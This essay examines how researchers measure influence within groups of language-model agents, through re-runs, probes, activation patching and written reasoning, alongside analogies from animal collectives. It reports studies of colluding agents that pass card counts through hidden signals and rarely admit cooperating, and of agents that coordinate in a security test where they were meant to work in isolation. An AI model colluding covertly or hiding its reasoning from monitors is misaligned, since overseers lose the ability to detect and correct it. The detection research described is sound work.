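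Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly on its own with high confidence. They added arguments from three other language models for the same wrong answer. When the arguments appeared in a message from the user, the model switched to a wrong answer on 76% of the questions. When the same arguments appeared as the model's own earlier messages or as the result of a tool call, it switched on 98% in both cases.

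*Who Convinced Whom* found that agents were more likely to choose a peer's answer when the peer's message was relabelled as their own previous answer, with the text unchanged. In the three models tested, relabelling would raise the chance of choosing that answer over the other from 50% to between 68% and 79%. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. *Herd Behavior* (Cho, Guntuku and Ungar, 2025) also reports that the format of peer information strongly affects how much agents conform. A researcher who pastes a group's messages into one long prompt may therefore measure a response that the agents never had in the group.

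With the context intact, a few hundred runs can be enough to measure a strong influence. Suppose a researcher restores P's context just before its last message, then runs P 200 times with R's objection and 200 times without it. P answers "hold" 180 times with the objection and 30 times without it. The objection raises the probability of "hold" from 15% to 90%, an increase of 75 percentage points with a standard error of about three points. At most a sixth of the "hold" answers given with the objection (15 of every 90) would have occurred without it.

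A message's influence can depend on the other messages. Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried four peers, with the arguments in a user message. The model switched to the wrong answer on 80% of questions when all four supported it, but on only 13% when three did and the fourth argued for the correct answer. Switching any one of the four messages to the correct answer would have removed most of the effect, so the four individual effects add up to far more than the effect of all four together.

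### Long-running agents

P's context is a few short messages, but an agent that has worked for hours with tools also depends on files, web pages, running programs and other agents. A researcher can repeat one decision with only the complete context at that moment, including any hidden instructions missing from the log, but has to restore everything else the agent depended on to repeat what followed. The researcher can't safely repeat some actions, such as sending an email, and needs a simulated tool for those.

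Even if the agents are restored perfectly, they are unlikely to repeat a long run exactly. If each step has a 95% chance of matching the recorded one, all of the next 50 steps match in only 8% of runs. Once one step differs, the other agents read different messages and respond differently. The researcher therefore has to compare many runs with a message and many without it, which gets expensive for a group that works for hours.

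The model may also recognise an artificial situation, for example because the simulated files look too tidy, and behave differently. This doesn't affect Baumann and Starnini's comparison, since the single agents and the cascade agents saw identical prompts. It becomes a problem when the recorded group worked on real systems and the re-run uses simulated ones. Repetition alone can't reveal to the model that it is being tested, because nothing carries over from one query to the next, whereas a fish shown the same stimulus 200 times would probably get used to it.

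Before changing anything in a re-run, researchers can check it by repeating several hundred recorded decisions, each several times with its context as logged. Among the decisions for which the repeats give "hold" about 70% of the time, the log should show "hold" in about 70% of cases. A clear mismatch would mean the log lacks something the agents responded to.

### Probes

Re-running shows whether a message changed an answer. But if P writes "release" with and without R's objection, re-running can't show whether the information in the objection was lost before the decision or was still present and had no effect. To find out, a researcher has to look at the activations.

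Llama-3.1-8B processes a text in 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every piece of the text. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier pieces to later ones. The last piece's vector after the final layer determines the next piece of output.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors. To build one for R's objection, the researcher would collect many contexts, half with an objection and half without, and save the vector from each at one layer just before the answer. The simplest probe uses the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the average is (2.5, 0.5) with an objection and (0.5, 0.5) without one. Only the first number differs, and the midpoint between its two averages is 1.5, so a new vector of (2.2, 0.9) counts as "objection". The researcher then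 tests the probe on questions that weren't used to build it.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A high score shows only that the information is present in the activations. *Who Convinced Whom* described the peer either as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public. A probe on Qwen3.5-9B's activations distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.85, but the description barely affected the answers, moving an even choice to about 52%. A description of the peer's track record moved an even choice to about 64%.

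The chance level can also be far above 0.5. In another experiment, probes for emotions and moral concepts separated moral questions from knowledge questions even after the researchers had shuffled the concept labels. Because the activations already differed by topic, many arbitrary directions separated the two kinds of question. At Qwen's best layer, a tenth of the shuffled probes scored above 0.93, so a score of 0.85 from a probe built with the correct labels would have been unremarkable. Comparing that score with 0.5 would repeat the mistake of judging agreement between copies against fair coins.

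### Interventions on activations

A researcher has to change information to find out whether a model uses it. In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model without the peer messages and saves the vector at one layer, just before the answer. The researcher then runs the model with the messages, replaces the corresponding vector with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model goes back to the answer it gave without the messages, the messages had acted through that vector.

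Kumarappan and Mujoo did this with the 400 questions and three wrong peers. The peers' messages lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.76. Patching had no effect at layers 10 to 12, restored 0.29 at layer 14 and restored 0.67 at layer 16. From layer 18 on, it recovered 97% of the loss.

Patching at late layers is partly guaranteed to succeed, because the final vector determines the answer. The layer where restoration begins is more informative. A patch at layer 10 probably fails because later layers attend to the peers' messages again and undo it. By layer 18, the messages have had nearly all their effect on the final vector.

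*Who Convinced Whom* instead blocked attention from all later text to the messages of peers who disagreed, in live debates between three copies of a model. It compared the result with replacing those messages with neutral filler. Blocking removed all of the messages' effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% of it in Qwen3.5-9B. In 24 of Qwen's 32 layers, information also travels through a running summary of the text that attention blocking doesn't affect, so a researcher who relied on blocking attention alone would underestimate the influence of peers.

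Blocking attention only from the last piece of text removed just 20% to 30% of the effect, whereas Kumarappan and Mujoo restored nearly everything by changing the last vector alone. These results are consistent if the peers' messages first affect the text that follows them, and that effect then reaches the last vector.

The researchers also tried writing one agent's vector directly into another's computation in place of the first agent's message. This produced at most about 11% of the effect of the written response, and 4% or less in two of the three model pairs.

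### Activations from groups

Few studies have read activations in groups of agents, and some of them simplified the group. Kumarappan and Mujoo, for example, generated the peers' messages in advance, so the peers never reacted to the model they were arguing with.

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, looked for subgroups by estimating the mutual information between the activations of every pair of agents and searching for the split that cuts as little of it as possible. For example, if four agents share 1 bit within each of two pairs and 0.1 bits between any two agents from different pairs, the total is 2.4 bits. Separating the two pairs cuts 0.4 bits, or 17%.

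Berg and colleagues report that their method recovered the groups they had built into a game for twelve small neural networks. But members of a group received the same target as input and never saw one another's actions, so their activations would be related without any communication. In the language-model part, all the "agents" were positions in one text read by a single model. The researchers also say that their measure can't distinguish direct influence from shared prompts.

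To detect secret cooperation, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on the activations of individual agents in simulated committees, some of which contained colluding agents. They combined the agents' scores into one score for the group and tested the probes on blackjack games in which colluding agents passed on card counts through hidden signals. For each of four open models, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples of the probes' training data.

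These numbers probably overstate how well the probes would work in practice. No single way of combining the scores worked best on every task, and someone monitoring a real group wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. The training examples also came from agents that had been told to collude, so the probes may partly detect that instruction. They transferred only partially to groups that colluded without being told to.

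### Written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning seems to offer the same information without access to activations. For example, P wrote "R is right about that file", which appears to explain its reversal. *Who Convinced Whom* tested how much such text reveals, using agents that were about to change their answer. The software forced each agent to answer before it had written any reasoning, then compared that answer with the one it gave after reasoning. The table shows how often the two answers matched.

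| Model | After reading peers | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the changes that followed a debate message, the new answer was already the most likely one before the agent started writing. For Qwen, the gap between the two conditions remained with meaningless filler of the same length. Agents that kept their answer already gave it 97% to 99% of the time when interrupted, so few seem to have favoured their peers' answer at first and then reasoned their way back to their own.

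This makes written reasoning weak evidence of how an agent reached its decision, though the reasoning can still be true. P may have settled on "hold" as soon as it read R's message and still be right that the message caused its decision. Reasoning also affects the agents that read it, and for Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its answer had about twice the effect of the answer without the reasoning. The three models are small, and models that reason for much longer may settle more of their answers while reasoning.

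Agents' reasoning can also omit important information. In one of the outside environments that Rose and colleagues used, agents stated that they were cooperating in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

### Access and the choice of variable

These studies read activations only from open language models, and the three in *Who Convinced Whom* have roughly 8 to 10 billion weights each. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the strongest commercial models, though the companies that run those models could.

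Researchers also haven't agreed on which variable to measure. A bird has one heading at any moment, whereas an agent has thousands of activation values at each layer for each piece of text. Kumarappan and Mujoo used the last vector, Berg and colleagues the dependence between whole activation patterns, and Rose and colleagues the score of a trained probe, so their results can't be put on a common scale. A layer or direction that matters in one model has no obvious counterpart in another.

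Neuroscientists face some of the same problems with less access. They can record from neurons in some moving animals, but usually from a small fraction of the cells and in few individuals at once. They can also stimulate or silence cells, and they know what a few signals mean. For example, each head-direction cell in a rat fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction.

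## Evolved function and engineered purpose

Biologists can often say what a behaviour is for, because natural selection favours behaviour that helps animals survive and breed. They interpret measurements of groups in the same way. Attanasi and colleagues write that the crucial task of a living group is to respond collectively to its surroundings. The midges' long correlations would help with that, because a disturbance that only a few notice can affect the flight of many others. In a starling flock the disturbance could be a falcon, and birds that can't see it yet would turn because their neighbours do. Biologists therefore see a strong collective response as protection against predators, and a swarm of male midges as a way to attract females.

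These interpretations go beyond the measurements. Attanasi and colleagues measured how the midges' changes of direction were related, but not whether strongly correlated swarms attract more females. For that, the interpretations rely on the theory of natural selection, and biologists have long argued about how far the theory extends from individuals to groups.

### Adaptations and by-products

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams distinguished group-level adaptations from by-products of selection among individuals. A group-level adaptation is a trait that spread because groups with it did better than groups without it. A herd of deer may be fast only because selection favoured fast individuals, in which case the herd's speed is a by-product. Williams thought biologists should assume a group-level adaptation only where selection among individuals can't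 explain the trait.

In "Geometry for the Selfish Herd" (1971), William Hamilton showed that grouping can be a by-product of each animal reducing its own danger. In his model, frogs sit around the edge of a pond, and a snake surfaces at a random point and eats the nearest one. A frog's danger zone is half the gap on its left plus half the gap on its right, so a frog with gaps of 8 and 12 metres has a zone of 10 metres. If it jumps into the middle of a 6-metre gap between two other frogs, its zone shrinks to 3 metres. But its old neighbours now have a 20-metre gap between them, and their zones grow by 6 and 4 metres. The zones of all the frogs still add up to the length of the edge.

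The frogs end up in crowded heaps, but the snake still eats one frog per visit, so crowding hasn't lowered the average risk. An observer would measure high density and clear responses to neighbours, and a test for interaction would correctly come out positive, but none of this would show that crowding benefits the group.

A midge swarm could work the same way. If females come to the landmark, each male does best by flying there too, and he may adjust his course to other males only to avoid or compete with them. The correlations are good evidence that the males interact, but they don't show that selection ever favoured one swarm over another.

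### Two accounts of function

In a 1973 article, Larry Wright proposed the first of philosophy's two main accounts of function. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The heart's function is to pump blood, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Hearts also make a noise, but no animal has a heart because of the noise. *"Why" Functions* (1987), a dissertation that defends this approach, explains that the "because" holds if some process selected X from several options for doing Z. For Wright, that process could be natural selection or a person's conscious choice, so his account can also be applied to machines.

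Karen Neander tied function more closely to biology, defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Ruth Millikan describes two ways a thing can have a function. It can be a copy of earlier things that people or nature went on copying because of what they did. Or a device with a function of its own can produce it to do a job, which gives it a derived function even if it is the first of its kind. Such a thing may be unable to do its job because the device that produced it was working under abnormal conditions. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Functions* (1993), much of the literature after 1973 in effect refined Wright's idea, although several of the writers resisted that description.

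In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins objected that earlier writers had assumed, mostly without argument, that a thing's function explains why it is there. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. For example, anyone explaining how blood circulates has to mention that the heart pumps, whatever the heart's history. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity one wants to explain.

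Suppose a programmer sets up five agents and by mistake leaves one unable to read the others' messages, and that agent keeps catching errors that the other four persuade one another to accept. Its isolation has a function on Cummins's account, because it helps the group avoid errors, but not on Wright's, because it is there by accident. If the programmer notices the benefit and leaves the agent isolated for that reason, the isolation then has a function on Wright's account too.

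### What selects an agent group

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its outputs score better, and usually the output of one model is judged at a time. In that case selection acts on the individual model, and any pattern the copies show as a group is a by-product, like the speed of the herd. As far as is publicly known, nobody trained De Marzo and colleagues' models to agree with 49 other agents on the letter k or z. On Wright's account, their unanimity therefore has no function. On Cummins's account, following the majority has a function if the capacity in question is reaching agreement, but is a fault if the capacity is noticing the majority's mistakes.

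Training can also act on the group if a developer runs copies together and rewards the team's result. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, an evolutionary simulation of cells, uses a reward of this kind. Each cell's reward depends on how well the whole collective performs, so it is very uncertain for any one cell. In machine learning, the problem of working out which member earned a shared reward is called credit assignment.

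Few biologists object to calling the liver an adaptation of the body, because a body's cells carry nearly the same genes and selection acts on whole bodies. Copies of a model are at least as alike as those cells, but sharing weights doesn't give the group a function unless some process keeps or discards the weights according to how the group performs.

A designer who tries several group designs and keeps the best one selects among groups. If a company adopts Dochkina's sequential arrangement because it scored highest of four, taking turns has a function in that company's system. Not everything the chosen group does has a function, though. Some of Dochkina's agents withdrew from tasks, and withdrawing has a function only if it helped produce the score. A designer who never compares a design with another can still give it a derived function, but the design may perform that function badly without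 anyone knowing.

An automated search makes the same kind of choice without a person, by trying different networks and keeping the links that improve the result. *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* lists this optimization over links among the existing ways of setting up a group. It proposes a different method, in which agents answer independently and then estimate each other's contributions with an approximation inspired by the Shapley value. The software routes information from the high contributors to the others.

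The Shapley value is a member's average contribution over all the orders in which a team could assemble. Suppose a team decides correctly 50% of the time with neither Q nor R, 70% with Q alone, 60% with R alone and 90% with both. Q adds 20 points if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its value is 25. R's value is 15, and together they account for the 40 points gained. The Shapley value is close to a measure of function in Cummins's sense, since it doesn't depend on why Q is in the team.

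| Process | What it chooses among | What the choice acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one model's outputs | Versions of the weights | The single model |
| Training copies together for a team reward | Versions of the weights | The group |
| A designer's comparison of group designs | Arrangements of agents | The group |
| Automated search over links | Communication networks | The group |
| Routing by estimated contribution | Agents' answers within one run | Individual answers |

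### A Dunbar's number for agents

Among primates, species with a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar's number extends this pattern to people. De Marzo and colleagues take the human limit as 200 and plot it beside the critical sizes of their models, with a knowledge-test score in place of brain size. They also simulated what happens when a group exceeds its limit. A group of 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B had ten units of time to agree. If it failed, the software split it in two according to opinion, and each part tried again on a new choice. Large groups kept splitting, while small ones, including one of 25 agents, agreed quickly and stayed whole.

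The comparison has some merit, because both the human limit and the critical size concern groups that have to settle matters without leaders or formal rules. The human point also lies close to the trend for the models, although De Marzo and colleagues did not use it to fit the trend. De Marzo told Dolan that the team approached agents as one would humans and other animals, by asking what a population does rather than what a single member knows, which is a sensible way to choose experiments.

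But the two numbers measure different things. Dunbar's number is about relationships that people keep up over years. The agents had no memory and saw their "friends" under random names, so they had no such relationships. Their critical size is only the largest group that readily becomes unanimous about a meaningless choice. Nobody has given people the same task, so there is no comparable figure for humans. The researchers also set the rule for when a group splits. Under that rule, a single dissenter among 150 agents would have been enough to divide the group, whereas people who disagree about a minor choice usually remain friends.

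Biologists find the link between brain size and group size in primates interesting because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a species with a large brain presumably gains something from it, possibly the ability to live in larger groups. Models went through no comparable process that favoured higher test scores because they allowed larger groups. Test scores and group size may both simply increase with more training.

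The pattern is also weaker than the analogy suggests. Primate group size follows a power law, but De Marzo and colleagues fit an exponential to the models. They leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of the fit because they have only a lower bound for it. GPT-4 Turbo's critical size was about twelve times that of GPT-4o, and general capability is unlikely to explain the difference, since the tested versions date from April and May 2024. In the abstract of the *Science Advances* version, De Marzo and colleagues write only that critical size grows "rapidly" with capability, where the preprint had "exponentially".

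The University of Konstanz's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, went further, announcing that AI "has a Dunbar number". ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* is more careful. It calls the human limit debated and points out that the experiment had no correct answer, reward or unequal information. In that article, De Marzo says the results reveal one basic ingredient of cooperation but don't prove that agents can handle complex tasks as a team.

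### One model as twelve mathematicians

McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, describe living things as layers, from molecular networks to swarms, in which parts work together to achieve specific outcomes. Maltsev (2025), in *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence*, an unreviewed preprint, claims to find such collectives in a language model. He prompted DeepSeek R1 to write the discussion at a conference of twelve mathematicians, each with a short description of expertise. The problem came from group theory, the study of sets whose elements can be multiplied and inverted. The mathematicians had to prove that if two elements x and y generate a group and satisfy xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y, then the group contains only the identity element, 1.

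When Maltsev asked the model directly, its proof failed because it treated an element and its square as equal. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (2025) had already reported that no off-the-shelf model could readily solve this problem. The conference took 181 speaking turns over three cycles and ended with a correct proof. The central step of the proof shows that y⁶ = y⁴, so y² = 1, and the rest follows in a few lines. During the conference, Mathematician 8 found an error in a draft, Mathematician 10 confirmed it, and Mathematician 6 repaired it. Both attempts used the same weights, so the difference came from the prompts or chance.

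Maltsev sees three biological hallmarks in the transcript: division of labour, chains of error repair, and a phase transition from disorder to consensus. However, one model wrote all twelve parts in a single text, so the transcript doesn't record a group's behaviour, and no speaker could know anything that the others didn't. The prompt asked for speakers who stay in character and criticise each other's claims, and the model's training text is full of human discussions to imitate.

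The evidence for division of labour is two errors, each found by a speaker with suitable expertise. Maltsev assumes that 2 of the 12 speakers would have suited each error, which gives a probability of (2/12)², or 0.028, of both matches occurring by chance. But several of the twelve were experts in manipulating equations like these, and with four suitable speakers the probability would be 0.11. One match is also doubtful. Maltsev credits Mathematician 12's correction of a misused term to his expertise in algorithmic methods, but the prompt had instead given him a "deep understanding of relation consequences".

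For the phase transition, Maltsev calculated the entropy of the speaking order, which measures how hard it is to predict who speaks next. It fell from 2.27 bits in the second cycle to 0.25 in the third, but the second cycle had 85 turns and the third only 16. With twelve speakers, most spoke only once or twice in the third cycle, and a speaker who is followed by someone only once counts as perfectly predictable. A completely random speaking order would average about 2.2 bits over 85 turns and about 0.5 over 16, so most of the drop comes from the third cycle being shorter. The rest may come from the review prompt, which told the mathematicians to speak "one by one".

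Maltsev also acted as chairman, deciding when the mathematicians should review, repair or stop, and his method has the operator keep a list of errors. He argues that the collective intelligence lies in the coupling between person and model. That may be so, but comparing one direct question with a long, moderated discussion can't show which feature of the discussion helped.

The length of the dialogue is a plausible explanation. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* speculates that the problem is hard because it requires a deep search through equations derived from the original two, and nearly 3,900 lines of dialogue allow a long search. The experiment lacks a control in which the same model is asked just as often to check and repair its own proof, with no mathematicians in the prompt. The problem also has a published solution that the training data probably includes, although Maltsev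 presents the success as going beyond that data.

### Substitutes for fitness

An animal's behaviour is judged by its effect on fitness, but for agents somebody has to supply the standard, usually success at a task. Suppose each of 51 agents independently picks the right one of two answers with probability 0.6. Their group opinion is typically about 0.2, and a majority vote is right about 93% of the time. If the other 50 all copy the first agent instead, the group opinion has magnitude 1 and the group is right 60% of the time. The independent group is less ordered but much better at finding the right answer. If the task is instead to settle on a common file format, and any format will do, copying always succeeds and independent agents almost always fail.

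A group's success at a task means little without a comparison. *Collective Intelligence Quanitifed for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving*, a study of people, defines collective intelligence as a group's ability to produce better solutions than its members could individually. Its groups beat the average individual on hard problems but not on easier ones. However, a group can beat its average member without beating its best one, and the paper acknowledges that group work may have helped by making people think for longer. To rule out both explanations, an agent group should be compared with the best available single agent, given as many attempts and as much text as the whole group. A second comparison, with a group whose agents cannot exchange messages, shows whether the messages added anything.

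Some effects of interaction can be scored only against a chosen standard. Flint and colleagues mention earlier findings that debate between pairs of agents improved factual accuracy and that groups of three made more utilitarian moral judgments than single models. Greater accuracy is an improvement by any ordinary standard, but whether more utilitarian judgments are better depends on one's view of utilitarianism.

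Task success is also a narrower standard than fitness. An animal's fitness reflects every drawback of a behaviour, such as lost energy or time, but a task score includes only what its designer put in. A score based only on accuracy would leave out the extra text that Fortuna and Bertalanič's agents wrote in their debates for a small gain. A designer can subtract a penalty for extra text, but has to decide how large it should be.

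A standard of success for the individual agents may also differ from one for the people they affect. De Marzo and colleagues expect coordination to be useful where no option is better than another, and dangerous among trading programs, which could crash a market by acting together. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code. The majority force could be equally high whether coordination is useful or harmful.

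The information measures have the same limitation. When Riedl prompted each agent to consider the others, several of his measures of coordination changed, but the groups did not win significantly more or less often. In the security test that METR investigated, the agents were supposed to work in isolation, so any coordination between them counted as a failure of the test, even if it helped them with their task.
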